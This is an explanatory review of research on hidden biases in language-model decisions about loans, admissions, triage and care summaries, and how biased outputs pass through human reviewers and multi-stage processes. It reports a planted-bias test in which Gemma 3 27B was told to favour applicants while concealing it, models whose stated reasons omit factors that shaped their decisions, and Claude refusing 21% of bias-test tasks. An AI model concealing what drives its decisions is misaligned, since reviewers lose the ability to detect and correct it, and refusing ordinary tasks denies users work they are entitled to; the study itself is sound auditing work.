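To test whether the audit could find known biases, the team planted some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to favour applicants with a particular trait, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The audit detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identifying the direction correctly each time, and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. In the six misses, the model that checks whether the stated reasons mention the trait had wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as a mention.

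This test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the hidden instruction told Gemma always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other. That should shift decisions far more than 2 to 6 points, so the 85% detection rate does not apply to weak biases. When the team ran the whole loan audit on Gemma 3 12B five times, it found the preference for women every time, the preferences for English proficiency and formal tone four times, and the preference for ethnic minorities only twice. No preference changed direction between runs.

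The 30% cut-off is arbitrary, but moving it would change little because models tend to cite a cue either very often or hardly at all. Only 8% of the cues had citation rates between 20% and 40% in flipped cases. The citation check is a larger source of error. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 explanations. When they disagreed, the check usually counted a citation that the readers did not find, so the audit probably misses some unverbalized factors.

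Arcuschin and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their 52 shifts, and 17 of the intervals include zero. But the intervals are too wide, because their method is designed for two independent groups and ignores the pairing of the cases. For religion, they give an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, whereas the paired test implies about 2 to 5.

They also call the shifts lower bounds, because their strict tests suppress borderline results. Strict tests do reduce the number of shifts the audit finds, but they tend to exaggerate the size of those it does find, since a cue is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its effect.

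The audit can find only cues that o3 proposes, and its synthetic applications are sometimes odd, such as the janitor's request to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. Real applications might produce larger or smaller shifts.

### Why Grok's openness is not evidence of fairness

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cited perceived minority status in 67.5% of its answers on unaltered university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The audit found no factors that influenced Grok's admissions decisions without appearing in its stated reasons, which might suggest that it was the fairest of the seven models.

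A cue that Grok frequently cites does not count as an unverbalized factor, however much it affects the decision. In admissions, Grok sometimes argued for accepting an applicant because their background "adds diversity value", although the instructions had not asked it to consider diversity. In lending, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's demographics and called them irrelevant. This does not guarantee that they had no effect, since Grok approved women 2.1 percentage points more often without citing their sex.

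Grok's comments don't prove bias either. The team writes that the same bias operates in Grok and GPT-4.1, but it dropped perceived minority status from Grok's audit before testing whether that cue changed any decisions. Of the 30 cues that were unverbalized factors in other models, three were also unverbalized factors in Grok. Grok cited another ten too often for them to qualify, and the remaining 17 had no significant effect on its decisions. An auditor would have to test the ten without the citation filter to learn whether they changed Grok's decisions.

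Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ had extensive training in reasoning. In the loan test, each had three unverbalized factors, and each cited about 97% of the cues that significantly shifted its decisions. Chua and Evans had earlier found that reasoning models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Such a hint is easier to recognise as an influence than an applicant's name.

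### Models that grade texts

Two studies of models as graders measured how often the models' stated reasons mention a cue. In the earlier one, *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. When the texts were factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. Neither model mentioned the labels in this test or in others that named a human, an expert or an AI as the author.

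A recent date could be relevant to a factual answer but hardly to a short story. GPT-4o still shifted by 16 points on short stories. The models had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The omissions are therefore less surprising than those in the loan audit, where the models reasoned first.

The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models and more kinds of label, and found that some models do mention the labels. On factual explanations, four of the models never mentioned the dates, but Gemma 3 27B did so in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%. The dates still shifted these two models' choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. In 46% of its reasons, Qwen3 also mentioned labels giving the author's race, although swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Whether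 a model mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label affected its choice.

### Longer reasoning for unfamiliar pairings

A model can also process stereotyped and unstereotyped material differently when the task leaves no room for a biased answer. Lee and Lai (2025) studied this in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when the pairings contradict a stereotype. They gave five models a rule, such as "men go with career and women with family" or the reverse, and asked them to sort one name at a time. They counted the tokens in each model's reasoning instead of measuring response time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, and the figures here come from the preprint.

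OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule contradicted the usual association. Three other models showed the same pattern in most tests, but for sex and race, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Claude often identified the exercise as a test of bias and refused 21% of the tasks, more than any other model. The topics in the models' reasoning did not readily explain the differences in token use.

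The extra tokens are not clear evidence of prejudice. All five models also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the test may mostly measure how unfamiliar a pairing is. Lee and Lai did not examine decisions about loans or patients, and longer reasoning about a woman's career need not lead to a worse decision about her. Their result is a reason to test decisions directly, even when a model's answers look acceptable.

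*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar gap in two small Gemma models. Their internal representations of a user's expertise varied with the user's race and gender, but the measured feature of their answers largely did not. These internal differences might affect other tasks, or they might never affect a decision.

### What a reviewer can learn from the reasons

Stated reasoning can still reveal a misread credit score, a rule the model applied wrongly or an openly improper argument, such as Grok's appeal to diversity. It can also contain a stereotype even when the decision is sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical questions, recommends checking explanations for stereotypes separately from checking whether answers change with the patient's demographics.

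A reviewer who sees only one file cannot use the model's reasoning to rule out the influence of an arbitrary cue. The janitor's income was unusual, and a loan officer who read only the refusal would have found the suspicion of fraud sensible. The fault is visible only by comparison with the other version, in which Claude accepted the same income without question. The same problem affects the reasons that a lender must give a refused applicant. "Debt too high" may be true even if the model would have overlooked the same debt in someone else's file.

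A reasonable explanation does not show that the model chose the right number. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which examines how far models trust sources of different identities, found the same written justification given with values from 0.5 to 1.0.

A reviewer can learn more from a model's stated reasons by comparing many of them. A lender could collect every application with a debt ratio near 40% and count how often the model calls that ratio acceptable for men and for women, or for applications written in fluent and in faulty English. A large gap would be worth investigating, although the groups might also differ in income or credit history. The lender could then use counterfactual pairs, which are applications identical except for the applicant's gender or the quality of the English, to test whether that difference caused the gap.

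## How a shifted output changes what happens to a person

Counterfactual pairs can show that a lender's model treats two applicants differently, but the applicants' loans also depend on what people and other software do with the model's output. A professional may follow a model's recommendation, or a member of the public may act on its advice. Someone may make a decision after reading a file that contains a slanted summary. Several automated stages may each apply the same shift, and many institutions may rely on one model or store its output in records that others use later. Experiments have tested the effect on professionals most directly. For the other routes, researchers have usually tested one step and inferred the rest.

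### Clinicians who receive biased advice

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave people advice from a deliberately biased language model. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

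Some participants received no advice. Others saw the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which the team had trained either to treat the groups alike or to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias. The advice was either a recommendation, such as calling the police, or a flag that only warned of a risk of violence.

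The table shows odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value above 1 means participants called the police more often for the group named in the row.

| Participants and group | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
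| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Clinicians and non-experts both showed a significant bias when given biased recommendations, but not when they decided without advice. Clinical training gave little protection. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that clinicians who called the police for half of the white men would do so for about 61% of the African-American men.

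The evidence that flags are safer than recommendations is good but uneven. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. But the clinicians' two odds ratios for African-American men, 1.54 and 1.12, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Clinicians also responded to flags from the unbiased model. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because those flags appeared unreasonably often. A shift of a few percentage points, which is more typical of current models, would give clinicians less reason for suspicion.

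*BiasLab* (2026) describes a similar result in hiring. People who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI assistance chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who received advice that did not depend on the patient's race or sex. Fifty US physicians watched either a white male or a Black female actor describe chest pain from the same script. They answered four questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

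This trial shows that doctors will change their minds after reading a model's advice, but it cannot show what biased advice would do. The equal gains are weak evidence that doctors rely on a model equally for all patients, because only 25 physicians saw each actor and all of them judged the same case. Every physician received advice, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time.

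### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one should question it. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice with serious errors in three of the six.

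The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI suggestions but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

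But doctors do not always rely on a model enough to benefit from it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who used only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Together, the trials suggest that doctors are poor at judging when to follow a model, which is a different problem from trusting it too much.

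*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* distinguishes occasional mistakes in advice from systematic biases that people might go on to repeat. A careful doctor has some chance of noticing a planted error such as a wrong diagnosis, but a slight systematic shift in borderline cases is much harder to catch, because it shows up only when someone compares many patients.

The same limit applies to a promising remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in half of the cases. Some physicians were shown the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating from three language models of different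 families. It would probably miss a bias that all three shared, and Arcuschin's audit found that models from five developers shifted in the same direction.

### Judges and loan officers with a score in front of them

Judges have followed algorithmic advice much less than the doctors in these trials did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a conventional scoring tool that uses age and criminal history.

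The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw the recommendation and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by less than 6 points. The share of people who had to post cash bail was nearly the same with the tool (25.6%) as without it (25.2%), and the tool did not significantly reduce the judge's errors.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that scoring tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. These findings are reassuring about scores but less so about language models, because a language model can give the judge a fluent argument for its recommendation instead of just a number.

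Judges can also introduce bias by selectively overriding neutral advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges' departures from algorithmic advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The evidence on differences by sex is mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Wisconsin trial, found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores. Later analyses found no significant effect on the judge's error rates for either sex.

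There is less evidence on lending staff. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites a study by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, where most managers did not change their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Managers who hold to their own beliefs would disregard biased recommendations as well as good ones. But the algorithm in that study was not a language model, and a lender that uses a language model for initial underwriting may leave its staff less time to form their own view.

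### How much of a 4-point shift survives review

Suppose that a model approves 60% of loan applications in one version and 56% when a cue changes, so its net shift is 4 percentage points. Reviewers follow the model in 75% of cases and otherwise decide for themselves. The final approval rate is

f × m + (1 − f) × h

Here f is the share of cases in which the reviewers follow the model, m is the model's approval rate, and h is the rate at which the reviewers approve the remaining cases. If h is 58% for both versions, the final approval rates are 59.5% and 56.5%. The reviewers' own decisions add the same amount to both rates, so the 4-point shift in the model's approval rate shrinks to 0.75 × 4 = 3 points.

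This result depends on three assumptions: reviewers follow the model equally often for both versions, whether they follow it is unrelated to whether the cue changed its recommendation, and neither the cue nor the model's advice influences them when they decide for themselves.

The value of f is easy to overestimate, because people often agree with a model by coincidence. The 75.5% agreement in the Wisconsin trial looks almost the same as the 75% in the example. Suppose the judge followed the tool in a share f of cases and otherwise agreed with it as often as when its advice was hidden. Then

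f + (1 − f) × 69.9% = 75.5%

which gives an f of about 19%. A 4-point shift in the advice would then change the final decisions by only about three-quarters of a point. The trial's margin of error allows anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 points. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating a judge's responsiveness to advice as a lower bound on how often the two agree. It also models judges who become more responsive as they see more recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found the reverse in practice, with the influence of algorithmic advice declining over time.

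The average value of f can also mislead if reviewers treat borderline cases differently from others, because a cue mostly changes recommendations in borderline cases. If reviewers follow the model in only half of those cases, a 4-point shift in recommendations becomes a 2-point shift in decisions, even if they accept nearly all its recommendations elsewhere. If they defer to the model when they are unsure, decisions could shift by almost the full 4 points.

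Review can widen the gap if reviewers question the system's decisions more for some people than for others. Suppose they accept every approval but overturn 25% of the refusals in the first version and 10% in the second. Approval rates then rise from 60% to 70% in the first version and from 56% to 60.4% in the second, so the gap grows from 4 points to 9.6. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups than others. It adds that human review is weak evidence of protection unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system, which matters wherever the law requires such review.

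### What members of the public do with medical advice

People who consult a chatbot directly do not always adopt its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study that asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

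When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions.

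Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing among them.

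Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This is only one pair, though, so the difference in advice could be random variation.

Bean and colleagues did not vary race, sex or tone, so their results don't directly show how much of a bias reaches users. If people ignore much of what a chatbot tells them, they should also ignore some of the biased advice. But incomplete messages could make the advice more biased. In the dizziness study by Tessler and colleagues, the gaps between social groups were largest when the case gave little clear diagnostic information, and the messages from ordinary users often lacked such information too.

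The models were older, tested in autumn 2024, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and a frightened person might follow advice more readily than someone playing a role. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people in these tests. When Bean's team replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

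*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes from this study and the test of ChatGPT Health that patients should not yet use public models for diagnosis or triage. The comparison with the control group supports this for diagnosis but not for triage, where people without a model were wrong just as often as those who used one.

Outside medicine, the effect of biased outputs on people's actions is still an inference. Kearney and colleagues found that two models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for US government benefits. A woman who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify may never apply, so no official would see her case and correct the mistake. But the experiment recorded only the models' answers and did not track whether people applied.

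### Care records that play down women's needs

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise men's and women's needs alike. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority's records and used Llama 3 to make a version of each with the person's gender swapped. After removing pairs that differed in other ways, Rickman had four models summarise both versions at several lengths.

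Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in themes or word use. Google's Gemma, a model of similar size and age, described men's problems more often and more directly than women's. The table shows how often some terms appeared in Gemma's summaries of records that differed only in gender.

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
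| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Use of health terms differed modestly overall, by 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some individual summaries differed a great deal. One man's summary mentioned that he had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the equivalent woman's mentioned only "health complications". Gemma's summaries often presented women as managing "despite" their impairments. The differences came mainly from omission. Rickman searched for medical conditions the models had invented and found only 18 cases across all the summaries.

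Omissions are hard for a care manager to catch because every statement in the summary may be true. The manager would have to check the summary against the original record, which is the work the summary is supposed to save.

Rickman infers that women could receive less care, or wait longer for it, because local authorities allocate services according to need. The inference is plausible but untested, since no care manager made a decision from these summaries. An in-person assessment would probably correct some of the difference, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of it. The MedPerturb experiment offers indirect support, because medical students gave different recommendations depending on whether they read a case as a summary or a conversation. Researchers could test this by giving care managers Gemma's two summaries of one record, edited so that both describe a woman. Any difference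 in the hours of care they allocate would come from the summaries, not from the managers' own views about men and women.

### The same shift at several stages

Suppose that an application must pass three automated stages, such as a document check, an assessment of income and a final credit decision. One group passes each stage at a rate of 80% and another at 76%. If the stages are independent, the share that passes all three is

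0.80³ = 51.2% and 0.76³ = 43.9%

The gap grows from 4 percentage points at one stage to 7.3 at the end. The second group's chance of success falls from 95% of the first group's to about 86%.

The calculation assumes that every applicant must pass all three stages, that each stage applies the same shift, and that passing one stage does not change an applicant's chance of passing the next. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If one model reads the same file three times, an applicant who passes the first stage will probably pass the others too. In the extreme case, where all three stages reach the same decision on each applicant, the final rates stay at 80% and 76%, a gap of 4 points. A later stage can also reduce the gap if it uses better evidence or has the opposite bias.

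Adding independent stages can shrink the gap between two groups in percentage points while widening it in relative terms. If the groups pass each of three stages at rates of 30% and 26%, then 2.7% and 1.8% pass all three. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.9, but the second group's chance of passing falls from 87% of the first group's to 65%. When few people succeed, an audit should therefore report the ratio of the pass rates as well as the difference.

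Few studies measure the effect of biased outputs across a whole decision process. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) measured in experiments how strongly language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves, then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In the simulation, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

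Data from real loans show a bias passing from one stage of lending to the next. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. The platform's underwriting model, which was not a language model, overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. The error carried through to prices, so men and Black borrowers received relatively favourable terms and the platform made less profit on their loans. This was a single error, and we can only infer whether errors build up when language models handle several stages of a mortgage.

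### One model in many institutions

A person refused by one lender can normally try another, but this helps less if both use the same model. Suppose an applicant tries three lenders that each refuse 20% of one group and 24% of another. If the lenders decide independently, all three refuse 0.8% of the first group and 1.4% of the second. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, the figures are 20% and 24%. The gap between the groups in the share refused by all three lenders rises from 0.6 percentage points to 4. Refusing the same people each time increases the harm when one approval would be enough, but limits it when an applicant has to pass every stage.

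This is a calculation rather than an observation of real lenders. Institutions that share a model may use different instructions, cut-offs and data, in which case their decisions would overlap only partly. Using different models would not guarantee independent decisions, because the models may have learned similar biases.

### Outputs that become part of the record

A biased output saved in a file can outlast the decision it was meant for. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested how nine leading models responded to stigmatising language in medical notes, meaning wording that portrays the patient negatively. All nine recommended less intensive treatment than they did for neutral notes, although the size of the effect varied between models and cases.

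Models can also produce wording of this kind. In one of Rickman's examples, T5, an older Google model, described a man as reluctant to accept a skin cream. Its summary for a woman whose case was otherwise identical left out the cream and described her as refusing care and being abusive. If such a summary entered her record, the next model to read it might recommend less treatment, even if that model had no bias about sex.

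Each study supports one half of this sequence, but neither tested the whole. The stigmatising notes were not summaries by another model, and T5 dates from 2019. A direct test would pass matched records through a current summarising model and give only the summaries to a second model for a treatment decision. Repeating this over several visits could show whether any difference fades as new facts arrive or grows as each summary builds on the last.

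## Changing the prompt, the input or the model

Correcting a biased output early keeps it from reaching reviewers, later stages and stored records. A hospital or lender can change the instructions it gives a model, the text it feeds in, or how it combines several answers. If it has access to the model's internal workings, it can also edit or retrain the model.

### Instructions to be fair

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence of instruction to the prompt. In Bowen's mortgage experiment, adding the words "use no bias" closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. In the Polish criminal cases, none of three added instructions removed the effect of the order of the evidence.

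The most likely reason is that the mortgage instruction was easy to connect with the cue. The prompt was a short list of facts with one line stating the applicant's race, and bias in lending usually means racial bias. The legal instructions asked for impartiality, care or readiness to justify the rating, but none mentioned order. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested models as graders, and its results fit this explanation. It examined authority bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of who seems to back it. A prompt that warned Claude Opus 4.6 about the bias corrected 62 of its 106 errors, while feedback from the model on its own judgments corrected only 28.

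Even for race and sex, an anti-bias instruction that works in a simple prompt can fail in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models screening job candidates. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Female candidates also gained an advantage, though usually a smaller one.

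Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 in that test because Claude 4 rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the preference, but deleting it made little difference. The added context may instead have moved more candidates close to the decision threshold, though they did not test this. Bowen's mortgage prompt had as little context as the simple hiring prompts, so a lender that adds its own underwriting guide should not assume that "use no bias" will still work.

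Instructing a very small model not to discriminate can make its decisions more biased. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) measured how much decisions differed by race among equally qualified applicants, on a scale from 0 to 50. Such an instruction raised the score of Google's Gemma 2B in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling the model that ignoring race was "very important" lowered the score to zero, because it then rejected every applicant. Anyone testing an instruction should therefore check the overall approval rate as well as the difference between races.

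### Removing the cue

Removing a cue from the input keeps it from affecting the model's answer. For example, a lender can delete the race field and replace the applicant's name with a number at almost no cost. This worked in Bowen's test with Freddie Mac loans, but those files contained little besides financial details.

More detailed files contain proxies for race, such as the applicant's university. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models to set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the models charged Black applicants an average of 18 basis points (0.18 percentage points) more than white applicants. The researchers then replaced race with a university, either the historically Black Howard University or Brigham Young University, where under 1% of students are Black. The models charged Howard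 graduates 9 basis points more than Brigham Young graduates, half the original gap. Some of this difference could reflect religion, since nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church.

Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect in the opposite direction. They anonymised résumés and added one line about an alumni group, and the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. A lender could also remove the applicant's university, which adds little to a credit file, but an employer who did so would lose evidence about the candidate's education.

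Removing a trait from the input can be dangerous in medicine. If the input omits that a patient with abdominal pain is a woman, the model may not include ectopic pregnancy among the possible causes. A hospital could include the patient's sex for some tasks and remove it for others, but this would be hard for a triage chatbot because the relevance of sex depends on the possible diagnoses, which the chatbot has yet to identify.

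Tone and dialect are even harder to remove, because that requires rewriting the message. The rewrite can lose a symptom or change its meaning, for example when a model "corrects" African American English. The rewriting model may also be biased, as Gemma was when it summarised care records, so it needs the same tests as the model that makes the decision.

### Running several versions of a case

An operator can make the decision depend equally on every version of a cue instead of deleting it. Software generates counterfactual copies of each incoming file, each with a different version of the cue, the model evaluates them all, and the software combines the answers.

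Suppose a triage model's estimate of the probability of an emergency is 6 percentage points lower when a patient is on Medicaid than when the same patient has private insurance. The hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so it sends patients to the emergency department when the estimate is above 16.7%.

| Patient | Estimate with Medicaid | Estimate with private insurance | Average | Decision from the average |
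|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 18% | 15% | Home |
| B | 15% | 21% | 18% | Hospital |
| C | 40% | 46% | 43% | Hospital |

With one run per file, patients A and B would go to hospital only if they had private insurance. With the average, insurance makes no difference for any of the three patients, but the decisions are not necessarily correct. If the higher estimates are accurate, patient A should have gone to hospital.

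The hospital could instead have a nurse see every patient for whom the two versions lead to different decisions, which would include patients A and B but not C. A nurse can ask another question or take a measurement. The hospital should hide the insurance line from the nurse too, or the nurse's own bias could replace the model's.

Each added cue with two versions doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination, so one cue needs two runs and five need 32. Review also takes staff time. At the 9% flip rate in the earlier loan example, a lender would send 90 of every 1,000 applications to a person. Some results would flip only because of random variation, but many of those applications would be borderline cases that deserve a second look.

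The method equalises treatment only if the software produces the same set of versions whichever version it starts from. This is easy when the versions differ only in a name or a line about insurance. The method also works for the order of evidence, because a court could have a model rate a case twice, with a different side's evidence last each time, and average the ratings. It doesn't work well for tone, because a calm message that software has rewritten to sound frightened will differ from one that a frightened patient wrote. The method also doesn't correct for cues that nobody thought to vary.

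Running the same version several times and taking a majority vote reduces noise, but it can increase a cue's effect on the decision. Suppose a cue raises the chance of approval from 45% to 55% on a single run. With a majority vote of five independent runs, the same cue raises it from about 41% to 59%, so the shift grows from 10 points to nearly 19.

### Stating the rule or the cost of each error

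A fixed rule reduces the influence of irrelevant details, which may be why hardship stories had no detectable effect when Chun and Elkins specified a minimum credit score. Triage has no equivalent cutoff, but a hospital can tell a model how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral.

Yamin and colleagues tested this on the cases that Mount Sinai researchers had written for ChatGPT Health. They used six models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for a probability and a recommendation in separate conversations. In some runs they asked for the recommendation without setting any priorities. In others they stated in plain words how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

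The team then fitted a logistic curve relating each model's decisions to its own probabilities. A model's threshold is the probability at which its decision changes from no to yes, and the earlier threshold formula converts it into a cost ratio. A single threshold generally reproduced between 80% and 100% of a model's decisions.

When given no priorities, the models put more weight on missed emergencies than on unnecessary referrals, by a margin that ranged from moderate to large. Because this default differs between models, a hospital that upgrades its model could unintentionally change its referral policy.

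### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies reconsidered

Yamin and colleagues used this method to reinterpret the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies. The tool identified the other 48% and sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 identified 94% to 100% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients.

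Yet all the models could distinguish the emergencies from the other cases, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. When one emergency and one non-emergency were chosen at random, the models gave the emergency the higher probability about 95% to 99% of the time. When the prompt specified that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini identified rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated priority rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

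They caution that the threshold does not explain the whole failure. Even at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, perhaps because it did not apply one consistent priority. They also could not reproduce the product, because the version that Mount Sinai tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or exact configuration.

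The reinterpretation also relies on the original test's two emergency scenarios, one of which is the disputed asthma case. A larger analysis of 1,248 case variants, which also counted the edge cases as emergencies, gave similar but weaker results. The models ranked patients correctly 88% to 94% of the time. Stating a cost ratio of five or ten raised the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini identified by about 30% and slightly increased unnecessary referrals.

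One result is hard to reconcile with the reinterpretation. GPT-5-mini leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies by default, but ChatGPT Health behaved as if avoiding unnecessary visits mattered more. Undisclosed instructions in the product could explain the difference. So could poor calibration, because a model that assigns low probabilities to true emergencies can miss them even with a cautious threshold.

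### Uneven responses to stated costs

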